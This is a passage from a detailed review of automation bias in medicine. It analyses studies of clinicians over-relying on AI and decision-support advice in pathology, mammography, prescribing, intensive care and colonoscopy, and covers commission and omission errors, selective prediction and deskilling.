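Rosbach and colleagues also measured anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to a piece of information such as a number on the screen. Suppose a pathologist correctly estimates 20%, the AI suggests 40%, and the pathologist settles on 30%. The AI has pulled the estimate across the 25% line, so the researchers count this as automation bias. A move from 50% to 60% after the AI suggested 70% would show the same pull, but only the anchoring measure would detect it because the estimate would stay above 25%.

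The standard way to measure the pull is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it completely. Both moves in the example have a weight of 0.5, which amounts to averaging the two estimates. This is usually sensible when the estimates are independent and of similar quality, but it becomes a problem when the advice is poor. Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI still influenced participants, though less strongly, when it was further from the truth than their own first estimate. In the intensive care simulation, the weight of advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations.

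Rosbach and colleagues used a modified version of this formula, which gave an average of 0.51. They also used a statistical model that predicted the final estimate from the AI's estimate, with a weight of 0.44, and the participant's first estimate, with a weight of 0.55. Both methods may exaggerate the AI's influence. The modified formula counts any change from the first estimate, even a change away from the AI's estimate. A pathologist who ignored the AI and estimated again would still tend to agree with it, because both estimates reflect the number of tumour cells in the image, and the statistical model would attribute part of that agreement to the AI's influence.

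### False alarms that readers dismissed

Wrong advice does not always make clinicians less accurate. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten experienced readers from the English breast screening service to interpret 60 mammograms, first alone and then six weeks later with commercial AI software. In 14 cases, the software marked areas as suspicious although the woman did not have cancer. The typical reader correctly decided not to recall 21% of these women when reading alone and 39% when using the software.

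The way the software presents its findings may explain this. It marks every area that scores at least 10 on a suspicion scale from 0 to 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram with three marks, two scoring 35 and one scoring 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked an area for recall when they worked alone, and two did so with the software. Readers may have taken the low scores as reassurance. If so, the marks were hardly advice to recall the woman, although the study classed them as false positives.

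On these false-positive cases, the readers also looked at each point for slightly less time with the software (an average of 0.54 seconds) than without it (0.56 seconds). Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' view that this shows a quicker, more superficial review. If so, the readers made fewer errors despite looking less carefully, so a shorter gaze doesn't prove that a reader followed wrong advice.

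### Experience

In the mammography experiment, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong. But some of that gap may come from skill at reading mammograms. An inexperienced radiologist who would have chosen the wrong category without the suggestion has made a persistent error, even if the suggestion was also wrong. The near-equal scores with correct suggestions don't show that the groups were equally skilled, because an inexperienced radiologist can score well by copying a correct suggestion.

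A second measure gives better evidence that experience reduces reliance. Dratsch and colleagues calculated how strongly each group was biased towards suggestions that were too high on the BI-RADS scale. The average bias was 4.0 for inexperienced radiologists, 2.4 for moderately experienced ones and 1.2 for very experienced ones.

In the pathology study, Rosbach and colleagues also found that more experienced participants relied less on the AI. They sorted participants into four bands, from under five years' experience to over 15. On their scale from 0 to 1, reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up, or 0.18 from the lowest band to the highest. Only two participants were in the lowest band, so the estimate for novices is weak. The measure covers reliance on good advice as well as bad, and an expert who ignores the AI loses some of its benefit. Participants who were more confident when working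 alone relied on the AI less, while those who were more confident when using it relied on it more.

In the intensive care simulation, doctors with less than five years' experience in the specialty would have stopped 79% of unsafe recommendations, compared with 83% for their seniors, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The junior doctors asked for a second opinion much more often (70% against 28%). Counting those requests, they stopped or escalated 94% of unsafe recommendations and the seniors 91%. A junior doctor working alone at night would not have that protection. The nurse in the simulation also tried to persuade each doctor to accept one of the two unsafe recommendations. Only two doctors, both junior, changed their minds and accepted it.

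### Time pressure

Rosbach and colleagues gave participants ten seconds per image for half of the images in each round. There were 19 negative consultations out of 280 judgements both with and without the countdown, but the researchers concluded that time pressure made the errors worse. In those cases, the final estimate was an average of 27.8 points from the true percentage with the countdown and 19.4 without it.

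This conclusion is weak because the researchers did not test the difference statistically. The distances varied widely, with standard deviations of about 21 and 17 points, and with only 19 cases on each side, a gap of eight points could easily arise by chance. "Worse" here also means further from the true percentage, which isn't necessarily more harmful to a patient.

Reliance on the AI rose significantly under time pressure, from 0.48 to 0.54 on the researchers' scale. But the scale counts any change in an estimate as reliance, and people give less consistent estimates when they hurry. Rosbach and colleagues also cite experiments outside medicine with conflicting results on whether time pressure increases reliance. A countdown on each image is a poor imitation of a busy laboratory, where the pressure comes from the number of samples waiting.

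### How far the results agree

Wrong advice lowered accuracy in the vignette trial and the older heart tracing studies, and it led some pathologists to abandon correct answers. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that wrong advice from a language model also misled physicians trained in AI literacy in a trial in Pakistan. The false alarms in the screening study are an exception, perhaps because the software indicated so little suspicion. Experience seems to offer some protection, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

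The studies don't agree on the size of the effect, and their figures measure different things. The pathology figure of 7% is a share of all judgements, including those made with good advice. Jabbour's 11.3% is a net fall from unaided accuracy. In intensive care, the 17% of unsafe recommendations that doctors would not have stopped includes cases in which they asked for senior help. The type of advice also matters, since an extreme drug dose is easier to recognise as wrong than a plausible but incorrect BI-RADS category. A single rate of commission errors would therefore mean little without information on how often the system errs and how hard its errors are to spot.

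## Omission errors: missing what the system does not flag

A doctor can discover that a software warning about two drugs is false by looking up that pair. But when the software misses a real interaction, as it did for the patient on warfarin, no warning tells the doctor which pair to look up. The doctor can find the problem only by repeating the software's whole search, checking every drug against every other drug and against the patient's allergies, test results and other illnesses.

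The number of combinations to check grows quickly with the length of the drug list. Three drugs make three pairs, but eight drugs make 28. If the patient also has nine conditions, allergies or test results that might rule out a drug, that adds 72 combinations, for a total of 100. Doctors don't check them one by one, because experience rules most of them out and a single reference entry covers many interactions. Still, a doctor can check a false warning about one of the eight drugs by reading one entry, but has to read all eight to check that no warning is missing.

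The absence of a warning is also ambiguous. The software may have checked the drug combination and found no problem, or its database may not include that combination, and the screen looks the same either way. An unmarked area on a mammogram is ambiguous in the same way, and so is a language model's answer that leaves out a test the patient needs.

### How hard the advice is to check

*Automation bias and verification complexity*, a systematic review by Lyell and Coiera (2017), links automation bias to the difficulty of checking the automation. Lyell and Coiera searched for studies published from 1983 to 2015 in which people made errors while using automation that they could have checked. Of the 890 papers they found, 40 qualified, and only six of those were about healthcare. They rated each task for verification complexity, which is how hard it is to check whether the automation is right.

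Lyell and Coiera found automation bias even in people doing a single task, though most researchers who study how people work with machines had believed it occurs only when people have several tasks to do at once. The single tasks typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and they were hard to verify. This makes sense, because checking a diagnosis can mean making it again, whereas a glance at a gauge is enough to check an alarm about it.

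The link comes from comparing different experiments, and tasks that are hard to check probably differ from easy ones in other ways. The studies also reported automation bias inconsistently, and few tested it statistically against a control condition. The review therefore gives a plausible explanation of when the bias occurs, but it can't show how much of the bias would disappear if checking were easier.

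### The prescribing experiment

Lyell and colleagues directly tested what happens when warnings are missing, in an experiment with 120 Australian medical students. The students, all in the last two years of their degree, prescribed for nine fictional patients on a simulated system. Each scenario gave a short history and a list of three or eight drugs, one of which was dangerous for that patient. A clinical pharmacist rated one of the nine dangers as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant.

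Each student worked through three scenarios without decision support, three with correct support and three with incorrect support. Correct support warned only about the dangerous drug, while incorrect support omitted that warning and gave a false one about a safe drug. The researchers randomised the type of support for each scenario so that differences between the patients would not explain the results.

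The students could open a standard drug reference from the order screen, the medication chart or the warning itself, and they had no time limit. The researchers told them that the warnings were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should "always double check" with the reference. For the scenarios without decision support, the researchers told them that the system would not check for errors and advised them to use the reference.

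| Decision support | Prescribed the dangerous drug (omission error) | Left out a safe drug (commission error) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Incorrect | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Lyell and colleagues count every dangerous prescription as an "omission error", even when students had no system to rely on. The 8.3% with correct support are cases in which students overrode a correct warning, for instance because the patient already took the drug. Only the rise from 49.1% without support to 77.8% when the system failed to warn is evidence that students relied on the system to catch the error.

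The paper reports this rise as "28.7%", but it is a rise of 28.7 percentage points, or a relative increase of 58% in dangerous prescriptions. The paper also reports that incorrect support increased prescribing errors by 86.6%, which is a relative change. That figure compares 597 errors of all kinds with 320, but the analysis covered 356 scenarios with incorrect support and 324 without support. If both totals come from those scenarios, errors per scenario rose by about 70%.

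As in Jabbour's 2023 trial, the unaided answers came from different cases than the aided ones, so the results give only a minimum for new errors. Without support, students avoided the dangerous drug in 50.9% of scenarios. When the system failed to warn them, they made new errors in at least 28.7% of scenarios, which means they wrote at least 56% of the dangerous prescriptions they would otherwise have avoided.

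The same calculation for false warnings gives 61%. Without support, students would have prescribed 92.6 of every 100 safe drugs, and with false warnings they left out at least 56.9 of those. The paper reports more omission errors than commission errors with incorrect support, but much of that gap existed without support. Compared with how the students performed alone, missing warnings and false warnings did about equal damage. A false warning is easier to check, but it interrupts the student and requires a response.

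The omission figure is hard to apply elsewhere because whenever the system missed the dangerous drug, it also gave a false warning about a safe one. The false warning may have made students feel that the system had done its job for that patient, or it may have made them suspicious enough to check the rest of the list. In ordinary use, a system that misses a dangerous drug often gives no warning at all.

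The students were also inexperienced. Only 5.8% reported any training in electronic prescribing, and without support they missed almost half of the dangers. An experienced doctor would catch more alone, so relying on the software could make them miss more that they would otherwise have caught, but they might also rely on it less. Lyell and colleagues say their results can't be used to infer how often the bias occurs in clinical settings.

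### Longer lists and interruptions

Students given incorrect support did not make more omission errors with eight drugs than with three. They prescribed the dangerous drug in 75% of the long scenarios and 79.2% of the short ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But this result is little evidence about whether more difficult checking leads to more bias, because the long lists were hardly more difficult to check. Without support, students missed the danger in 48.3% of the long scenarios and 45.8% of the short ones.

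Interruptions made no detectable difference either. In three of the nine scenarios, the system interrupted students while they were reading about a drug and made them calculate a dose before they could continue. The screen still showed their half-finished order when they returned, which probably helped them resume, but an interruption on a hospital ward may take a doctor away from the screen.

### What the students looked up

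The software logged which drug entries students opened. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) analysed these logs for the six scenarios without interruptions.

| Drug and type of support | Students looked up the drug | Error rate after looking it up | Error rate without looking it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous drug, no support | 47.1% | 35.4% | 57.5% |
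| Dangerous drug, missing warning | 15.4% | 45.9% | 82.8% |
| Safe drug, false warning | 48.9% | 45.9% | 82.8% |

(The matching error rates in the last two rows are a coincidence.)

Students looked up the dangerous drug a third as often when the system was on as when it was off. In the same scenarios, they looked up the drug with the false warning about half the time, so they were willing to check, but they mostly checked what the system had flagged.

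When the system failed to warn about a dangerous drug, students who opened the drug's entry still prescribed it 45.9% of the time, although the entry contained the information they needed. Lyell and colleagues connect this with "looking but not seeing", in which people fail to take in relevant information that is in front of them.

Judging from the logs, students also seem to have thought less about the drugs they did not look up. Without support, students who never opened the dangerous drug's entry still avoided the drug 42.5% of the time, presumably because they knew or suspected it was unsafe. When the system was running and gave no warning, this rate fell to 17.2%.

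A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose students with a missing warning had looked up the drug only 15.4% of the time but had otherwise made errors at the rates seen without support:

15.4% × 35.4% + 84.6% × 57.5% = 54.1%

They would have prescribed the dangerous drug in about 54% of scenarios, up from 47.1% without support, but they actually prescribed it in 77.1%. By this calculation, fewer look-ups account for about seven of the 30 extra percentage points. Fewer look-ups would account for more if the students who stopped looking things up were the ones who most needed to. But a remedy that only gets clinicians to open the reference would probably still leave many of these errors.

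Another analysis of the experiment, summarised by Lyell and colleagues, found that students who made omission errors experienced lower cognitive load, or mental effort, than those who didn't. This fits poorly with the suggestion in Lyell and Coiera's earlier review that reducing cognitive load could reduce automation bias. The students who made these errors had time to spare and put in less effort, so overload does not seem to explain why they missed the danger.

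### When the support stops being worth having

The experiment's results can be used to estimate how often the support could fail before students would do better without it. Let f be the share of scenarios in which it fails. Students prescribe the dangerous drug in 77.8% of those scenarios and in 8.3% of the rest. The support breaks even when the combined rate equals the 49.1% without support:

8.3 × (1 − f) + 77.8 × f = 49.1

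f = (49.1 − 8.3) / (77.8 − 8.3) = 40.8 / 69.5 = 0.59

Counting omission errors alone, the support helps until it fails in about 59% of scenarios. To count both kinds of error equally, add the two columns of the results table. Students made 56.5 errors per 100 scenarios without support, 13.6 with correct support and 142.1 with incorrect support:

f = (56.5 − 13.6) / (142.1 − 13.6) = 42.9 / 128.5 = 0.33

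The break-even point is then about 33%. Leaving out the interrupted scenarios barely changes the results, which become 56% and 31%.

Some real systems have performed worse than this. The four British systems that Fernando and colleagues tested in the early 2000s failed to give 61% to 83% of the warnings they should have given. If doctors had relied on them as the students did, all four would have caused more omission errors than they prevented. But Fernando's 18 prescriptions were a test set and may have been harder than everyday ones, and doctors might soon have learned to distrust the systems.

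Like the flight simulator estimate, this one assumes that people behave the same way whatever the failure rate. The support was wrong in half of the scenarios that had it, so students might have relied more on a better system. But even if they had missed every dangerous drug that came without a warning, the break-even point for omission errors would still be about 44%, so the support could fail often before it did net harm.

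False warnings are a bigger problem in practice than the 33% figure implies, because every scenario in the experiment contained a dangerous drug, while most real prescriptions are safe. Suppose 50 patients in 1,000 have a dangerous drug on their list, and the system flags all 50. At the students' rates, this prevents about 20 dangerous prescriptions. But each false warning causes an average of 0.57 commission errors, so false warnings for 36 patients, fewer than 4% of the total, would cause about 20 errors and cancel out the gain.

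This example probably overstates the harm from false warnings, since practising clinicians often override them. It also counts leaving out a useful drug the same as prescribing a dangerous one. If a commission error counts half as much as an omission error, the break-even point in the original experiment rises from 33% to 42%.

### Why a net benefit leaves the new errors real

If a system failed in 10% of scenarios, far below either break-even point, students using it would prescribe the dangerous drug about 153 times in 1,000 scenarios like those in the experiment, compared with 491 times without support. But in the 100 scenarios where the system failed, they would prescribe the drug about 78 times, compared with 49 times if they had worked alone. At least 29 patients would receive a dangerous drug because the student was using the system.

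Those 29 patients gain nothing from the hundreds of errors that the system prevents for others. The harm may also fall repeatedly on the same group. If the database lacks the interaction between fluconazole and warfarin, for example, the warning will be missing for every patient who takes both drugs until someone adds the interaction.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues make the same point in *Computer Aided Detection* about breast-screening software that marks suspicious areas. They say that those who design such tools and plan their use need to balance the potential benefit to some patients against the harm to others.

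### Cancers that the software did not mark

Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas on mammograms. It is meant to supplement the reader's own search, so an unmarked mammogram should not reassure anyone. But a reader who expects the software to mark cancers may search an unmarked mammogram less thoroughly.

After a British trial of computer-aided detection, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues investigated what happens when the software is wrong (*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, 2004). In the first of two additional studies, 20 readers looked at 60 sets of mammograms. Lyell and colleagues cite this work as evidence of omission errors in breast screening, where readers missed cancers that the software had not marked. They also cite a later paper by the same group, *How to discriminate between computer-aided and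 computer-hindered decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues).

AuntMinnieEurope reports that 50 readers in the British trial evaluated 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, with and without the software. The standard analysis found no net effect on detection. But when the researchers reanalysed the data, they found both positive and negative effects, depending on how good the reader was at detecting cancer and how difficult the case was.

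In the second analysis, which was exploratory, the researchers looked for patterns they had not specified in advance. Still, difficulty is a plausible reason for the mixture. Software is presumably more likely to miss faint or unusual cancers, which also most need a careful search by the reader. These products are more than twenty years old, and current software may miss fewer cancers, but a reader still cannot tell which unmarked mammograms contain a cancer the software missed.

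### Telling clinicians that the system has withheld its advice

One possible remedy is to show clinicians where the system is likely to be wrong. In selective prediction, the software withholds predictions that might mislead and notifies the clinician when it does. Developers usually evaluate this approach with simulations that assume the clinician will then decide as if there were no AI.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested that assumption with 259 US hospital clinicians. As in the group's 2023 trial, the cases were patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians decided whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient could need any combination of the three, or none.

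Each clinician assessed three cases without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the AI's predictions. The other 134 saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the predictions likely to do harm. Before they could continue, these clinicians had to confirm that the message did not indicate whether the patient had the condition.

The table shows results for the conditions that the AI mostly got wrong.

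| | Without AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatment, when the patient lacked the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatment, when the patient had the condition | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated almost all the extra unneeded treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. Clinicians failed to treat a condition as often when the AI gave no prediction as when it gave a wrong one. The reported increase in missed treatment is relative to working without AI and amounts to at least 11 new errors for every 100 conditions that needed treatment.

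Overall accuracy was five points higher when the predictions were withheld than when wrong ones were shown, so withholding them recovered less than half of the 12-point loss. Jabbour and colleagues tested each group only against the cases without AI, so it isn't clear whether chance could explain the five-point difference.

Clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed that it did not mean this. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the predictions still on screen drew attention to the other conditions. If the AI rates heart failure as likely and gives no score for pneumonia, a clinician may treat the heart failure and think less about pneumonia. Prescribing software could have a similar effect when it flags one drug but fails to warn about another.

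The test favored selective prediction because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. To make the system less than perfect, they also withheld some correct predictions, about 11% of the total withheld. A real system would not know the diagnoses, so it would let some wrong predictions through and probably withhold more correct ones.

The order of the cases also weakens the study's finding on missed treatment. Clinicians always saw the cases without AI first, so fatigue or haste may explain why both groups missed more in the later cases. On conditions that the AI mostly got right, however, clinicians missed slightly less in the later cases. This counts against that explanation, although the AI's correct advice could have hidden any effect of fatigue or haste.

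The study's prespecified main outcome was also the accuracy of diagnosis, not treatment. By that measure, withholding the predictions worked better. Accuracy was 63% without AI, 53% with wrong predictions and 62% with the predictions withheld. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% without AI to 46% with the predictions withheld, but the increase was not statistically significant.

Clinicians who had used decision support before seemed to cope better with withheld predictions. Their rate of missed treatment was two percentage points higher than without AI, compared with 13 points higher for clinicians who had never used decision support. The study was too small to test this difference, and the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, so their familiarity with decision support may not be the reason.

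## How reliance changes with use

Most of the experiments described so far tested clinicians in one or two short sessions. Over months of use, a doctor may check a reliable system less often, keep trusting it when patients' outcomes contradict it, or lose some of the skill needed to work without it. These changes lead to different errors, only some of which result from automation bias.

### Checking a reliable system less

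Suppose a doctor has used the same prescribing software for two years. At first, the doctor looks up drugs even when no warning appears. The checks take time and never find anything the software missed, so the doctor gradually stops making them. When the software later misses a drug interaction, the doctor misses it too. The doctor has become complacent, and the resulting omission errors count as automation bias.

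Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the laboratory research on complacency in 2010. In the best-known experiments, people performed two tasks by hand while an automated system monitored engine gauges and corrected any faults. People missed many more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between higher and lower. This effect largely disappeared when watching the gauges was their only task. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that experts are susceptible too and that practice alone does not solve the problem. They attributed the overlap between complacency and automation bias to people paying too little attention to the information that would expose an error.

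People may therefore be least likely to catch the rare failures of a very reliable system, even if that system causes fewer errors overall. Researchers could test this by showing the same failure to two groups of clinicians, one that had seen the system make mistakes and one that had not. None of the clinical experiments described so far made that comparison. In Dratsch's mammography experiment, for example, every radiologist saw the same opening run of correct suggestions.

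Colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, provides some indirect evidence. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) describes an experiment by Troya and colleagues that tracked people's eyes as they watched colonoscopy videos. Their eyes travelled a shorter distance when an AI was marking polyps, which are growths on the bowel lining, possibly because they searched less and waited for the AI's marks. But the experiment compared viewing with and without AI, so it doesn't show whether people search less as a system proves reliable.

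### Learning from patients' outcomes

Doctors might also discover that a system is wrong by seeing how their patients fare. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 223 people who said they were doctors. The researchers recruited them through a survey platform and did not independently verify their qualifications.

The doctors imagined treating an invented disease, Lyndsay syndrome, with an invented drug. Each saw 60 patients, one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified half as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug, then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

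The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The researchers took the difference between the two recovery rates as the correct rating.

| Experiment and label | Patients given the drug | Average rating | Correct rating |
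|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug, "high sensitivity" | 89.3% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Effective drug, "low sensitivity" | 55.7% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug, "high sensitivity" | 78.3% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug, "low sensitivity" | 36.8% | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the labels would have harmed real patients. If the doctors had treated the 30 "low sensitivity" patients as often as the others, about five more of them would have recovered.

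The doctors also made the labels look correct by following them. Because they gave the effective drug to more of the "high sensitivity" patients, about 19 of those 30 recovered, compared with about 14 of the other 30. They left only about three "high sensitivity" patients untreated, so they had little to compare the drug with. This explanation fits the useless drug less well. The doctors withheld it from about 19 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients, and about 13 of those recovered anyway, yet the doctors rated the drug close to moderately effective for that group.

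Participants might have believed that the useless drug worked even without the AI's labels. People often credit a treatment when most patients would have recovered without it, and Vinas and colleagues chose the high recovery rate for that reason. Neither experiment tested this with a group that saw no labels. Ratings also couldn't go below zero, so any careless answers would have raised the average. The labels do explain the gap of about 20 points between the two groups of patients.

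In the first experiment, the doctors rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average. Those who rated it lower were not detectably less likely to follow its labels.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that it may have been reasonable for the doctors to defer to the AI. The doctors knew nothing else about the disease, and the instructions did not say whether anyone had validated the system. In practice, doctors can consult the patient's history and other sources, but they may wait months to learn an outcome or never learn it. The doctors in the experiment learned every outcome immediately.

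A doctor who withholds an effective drug because of a wrong label makes a commission error, and this is automation bias. The doctor may also come to believe that a useless drug works and prescribe it to patients the system has never classified. The wrong labels may have contributed to that belief, but these later prescriptions are not automation bias, because the doctor has no system output to rely on for those patients.

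### Losing unaided skill

Clinicians who leave part of a task to a system also get less practice at it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI to mark polyps at the end of 2021. After that, the centres used the AI on some days and switched it off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

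They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous. They also counted any cancers. The rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

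The number of advanced adenomas, which carry a higher risk of cancer, barely changed, from 0.062 per colonoscopy before to 0.063 after. The adenomas that doctors missed may therefore have been mostly lower-risk, but advanced adenomas were too rare for a precise comparison.

The study had no comparison centres without AI, so anything else that changed at the same time could explain the drop. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on January 1, 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier workload could have lowered detection.

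The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues got a similar result after adjusting for age and sex, but the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of patients. Zhou adds that the study had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they search for polyps. The centre with the highest initial detection rate (39.7%) also had the largest drop (12.1 points). The researchers acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually high result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

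The colonoscopies with AI give another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, compared with 28.4% of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced. In an earlier randomised trial, the same product raised detection by about a fifth, so the rate with AI should have been about 34% if nothing else had changed. Something seems to have lowered detection both with and without the AI. Doctors could have lost skill that the AI only partly made up for, but tired doctors or patients with fewer adenomas would produce the same pattern.

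Osmani also questions whether doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. He suggests they may instead have changed their habits in a way that hurt their performance when the AI was off. If so, they could presumably recover faster than if they had lost the skill.

### Later colonoscopy studies

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and recorded how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

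| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's detection rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a drop to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss. The inexperienced doctors were still learning. They did their last-phase colonoscopies an average of about 17 months after their first-phase ones, and improvement over that time could have hidden a loss of skill.

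The two studies also differed in that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. Their measure leaves out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, so it would miss a decline in finding adenomas below that size.

A Japanese study is closer to the Polish one in that the AI remained in use throughout. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a centre that had installed AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms. Over three years, detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. It improved among doctors who had found many adenomas before the AI was installed, and the others showed no significant change. But as Pedersen and colleagues point out, doctors may improve over three years for other reasons.

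In a reply to letters about the Polish study, its authors called it hypothesis-generating and said trials must now establish whether the effect is real. The Norwegian and Japanese results make a large, lasting loss of skill less likely, but neither study's design could rule out a temporary one.

### Whether skill loss is automation bias

Some writers also use "automation bias" to mean skill loss. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the Japanese study, applies the term to over-reliance that might erode a doctor's performance over time. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, distinguish the two. They describe automation bias as deferring to a wrong suggestion at the bedside. Over a longer period, they argue, clinicians practise a task less once a tool takes it over, and focus on other tasks. With an AI detecting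 polyps, for example, a doctor might spend more time making sure that the camera shows the whole bowel lining. They consider this unsafe only if clinicians lose the abilities they need when the tool is absent or wrong.

When the AI is off, a doctor has no marks to rely on, so an adenoma missed then is not the result of automation bias. It also isn't a new error as defined here, because the doctor is working without the system.

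If clinicians lose skill while using AI, a study that tests them only after long use will count too few new errors. Suppose the AI fails to mark an adenoma that the doctor would have found alone two years ago, before using AI, but would now miss. The study would class this as a persistent error because the doctor now makes it without AI too, even though it is new compared with the doctor's performance before using AI.

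If doctors become worse at working without AI after using it, trials may also exaggerate its benefit. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this may have happened in randomised trials of AI in colonoscopy. Zhou responds that this suggestion is hard to support without checking whether the doctors who worked without AI in each trial had used it before.

### Learning from a system's mistakes

Experience could also make clinicians better at recognising wrong advice. A doctor who has often seen a computer mistake a patient's tremor for atrial fibrillation may check that diagnosis carefully and still trust the computer's other readings. This is different from trusting all its advice less. A doctor who goes from accepting 90% of correct advice and 60% of wrong advice to accepting 70% and 40% has become more cautious but no better at telling the two apart.

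There is little evidence that clinicians learn to make this distinction. In the gauge experiments, participants noticed more failures when the system's reliability varied, but they weren't treating patients. In Jabbour's trial of withheld predictions, experienced users of decision support seemed to do better, but not necessarily because of that experience.

Vinas and colleagues found that doctors who gave the drug to more "low sensitivity" patients rated it as more effective for those patients. The correlation was 0.40 with the effective drug and 0.57 with the useless one. Doctors using the effective drug may have learned to distrust the label, but since the correlation was stronger with the useless drug, doctors who used a drug more often may simply have had a better opinion of it.

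Omission errors are especially hard to learn from. If prescribing software misses the interaction between fluconazole and warfarin, the doctor may find out only if the patient bleeds and someone traces the bleeding to the prescription. If the patient is not harmed, the lack of a warning will seem correct.

*Do as AI say* (2021) suggests showing clinicians test cases that demonstrate a system's strengths and weaknesses when they start using it. Clinicians could then see problems that the system misses before a patient is harmed. The paper does not specify what this training should look like.

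## Is it automation, or any wrong advice?

A doctor might ask a colleague whether fluconazole is safe with warfarin, get the wrong answer and write the same dangerous prescription as the doctor who relied on software. If clinicians follow wrong advice from people as readily as from machines, the experiments described so far may have measured a general tendency to follow bad advice, which has little to do with automation.

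The argument that automation causes these errors has three premises:

1. Clinicians do worse when a machine gives them wrong advice.
2. They would not have done so without the advice.
3. They were misled because the advice came from a machine.

Dratsch's mammography experiment supports only the first, because the radiologists did no unaided readings.

Experiments that also measure unaided performance, such as Jabbour's 2023 trial and Lyell's prescribing experiment, support the second premise. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, 223 dermatologists classified 24 cases alone and then again with an AI's advice. Their accuracy fell by 7% when the advice was wrong and rose by 3% when it was right.

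None of these experiments can support the third premise, because all the advice came, or appeared to come, from a machine. Testing it requires giving clinicians the same advice from different sources.

### Wrong advice from ChatGPT

The trial in Pakistan mentioned earlier has become a focus of this dispute. Qazi and colleagues ran it from June to August 2025 and published it in *NEJM AI*. The preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, describes 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in how to use language models and check their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources.

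Half the physicians received ChatGPT's unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three other physicians, who did not know which group each answer came from, marked the answers. According to the trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), they awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

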